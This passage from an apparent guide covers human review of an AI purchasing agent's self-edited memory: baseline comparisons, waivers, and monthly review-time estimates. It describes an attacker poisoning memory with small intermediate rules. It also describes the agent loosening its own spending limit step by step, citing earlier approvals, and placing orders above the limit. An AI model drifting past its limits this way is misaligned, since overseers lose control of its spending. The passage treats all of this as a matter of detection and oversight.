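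Two baselines also make it harder to hide a large change by deliberately splitting it into small ones. Lefkovich and Rothenberg warn that a company could submit "step" devices mainly to serve as predicates for a more ambitious one. An attacker who can influence an agent's memory could likewise propose harmless intermediate rules, but comparing the memory with the original would still show the total change.

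The original may eventually need replacing too. If the company doubles in size, almost every reasonable limit will exceed the cap. The director would then get a request every month and might start to waive the cap out of habit. It would be better to set a new original. That should be a separate decision, made after checking the whole memory against the charter.

This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a series of originals can drift too. But each replacement is now rare and visible, and the company can keep the earlier originals on file. Zargar and Carr ask the FDA to publish the full ancestry of devices instead of just their immediate predicates. For a rule in memory, the full ancestry fits on one line, such as "$5,000 in March 2026, $8,000 in June 2027, $12,000 proposed". A director who reads that line can see that $12,000 is 140% above the first figure as well as 50% above the current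 one.

### What to do with a finding

Suppose a baseline review finds that the spending limit has reached $15,692. While the director decides whether to accept the change, the agent should follow the stricter of the baseline rule and the current one. This may delay some orders, but otherwise the agent could keep spending under a limit that the director may reject.

Tomas then uses the exported history to see when each rise came and what reason the agent gave. Twelve rises might justify a higher limit if they followed suppliers' prices, but they would be much weaker evidence if the agent's main reason each time was the previous approval.

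The director can accept the new limit, restore the old one, or set another. If the director accepts $15,692, it goes into the latest approved baseline with the date, the director's name and a reason. Without that record, the next reviewer will find the same difference and have to investigate it again.

If the director restores the old rule, somebody has to search for other notes that still reflect the looser practice, such as "Tomas prefers speed for orders below $15,000". They then have to compare the whole store with the baseline again and repeat the standard tasks. The company should also review the orders the agent placed without sign-off while the limit was too high, because restoring the rule doesn't undo them.

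If the agent keeps proposing to loosen the same rule, the company can move that rule into a read-only store that only a person can change. If an agent has drifted too far, Mint's article suggests replacing it with a successor that inherits the charter and what the company learned from the held-back tasks. This could mean starting a new store from the approved baseline and adding back only the facts that somebody has checked. That would probably be worthwhile only when nobody can tell which notes are causing the trouble.

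A waiver should have an end date. The director might allow $15,692 for 30 days while a large project finishes. The limit then returns to $5,000 unless the director decides otherwise. If the same waiver comes up a third time, the director should either change the baseline or enforce it.

### The cost of one month

Review time depends mostly on how many edits the agent makes and how long people take to read each one. All the figures in this example are assumptions.

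The agent makes 210 edits in a month with 21 working days. A program labels 12 of them as goal-relevant, and Tomas spends two minutes reading each one. He also reads a random tenth of the other 198 edits, about 20, for 30 seconds each.

Tomas does two baseline reviews, one after the tenth goal-relevant edit and one after a dream at the end of the month. Each lists 20 changed rules, compared with both baselines, and he spends a minute on each. Every three months he also reads a diff of the whole store, with 200 changed lines at ten seconds per line, and does a full read of 12,000 words at 250 words per minute. The table includes a third of the time for these two quarterly reads.

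| Task | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-relevant edits | 12 × 2 | 24 |
| Sample of other edits | 20 × 0.5 | 10 |
| Baseline reviews | 2 × 20 × 1 | 40 |
| Share of the three-month review | (33 + 48) ÷ 3 | 27 |
| Checking the exports | Fixed allowance | 5 |
| Total without a finding | | 106 |

Reading all 210 edits at 30 seconds each would take 105 minutes, so the combined procedure takes almost the same time in this example, but Tomas spends less of it on phone numbers and more on the rules. If he has to investigate a finding for 30 minutes and the director spends 15 minutes on the decision, the total rises to 151 minutes.

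The result depends heavily on the number of goal-relevant edits. If there were 40 instead of 12, Tomas would spend 80 minutes reading them individually. They would trigger four baseline reviews, and the dream would add a fifth. With no findings, the month's reviews would take about 220 minutes in total. An agent that rewrites its own rules this often probably needs a read-only rules file more than a faster reviewer.

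Reading only a sample of the ordinary edits saves time but can miss labeling errors. If the program wrongly labels two goal-relevant edits as ordinary, Tomas's sample has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. If he misses both, they may stay in use until the three-month review, and if the agent deletes them before then, only the exported history will show that they existed. A company that couldn't accept this risk could have Tomas read all 198 ordinary edits, which would add about 89 minutes a month.
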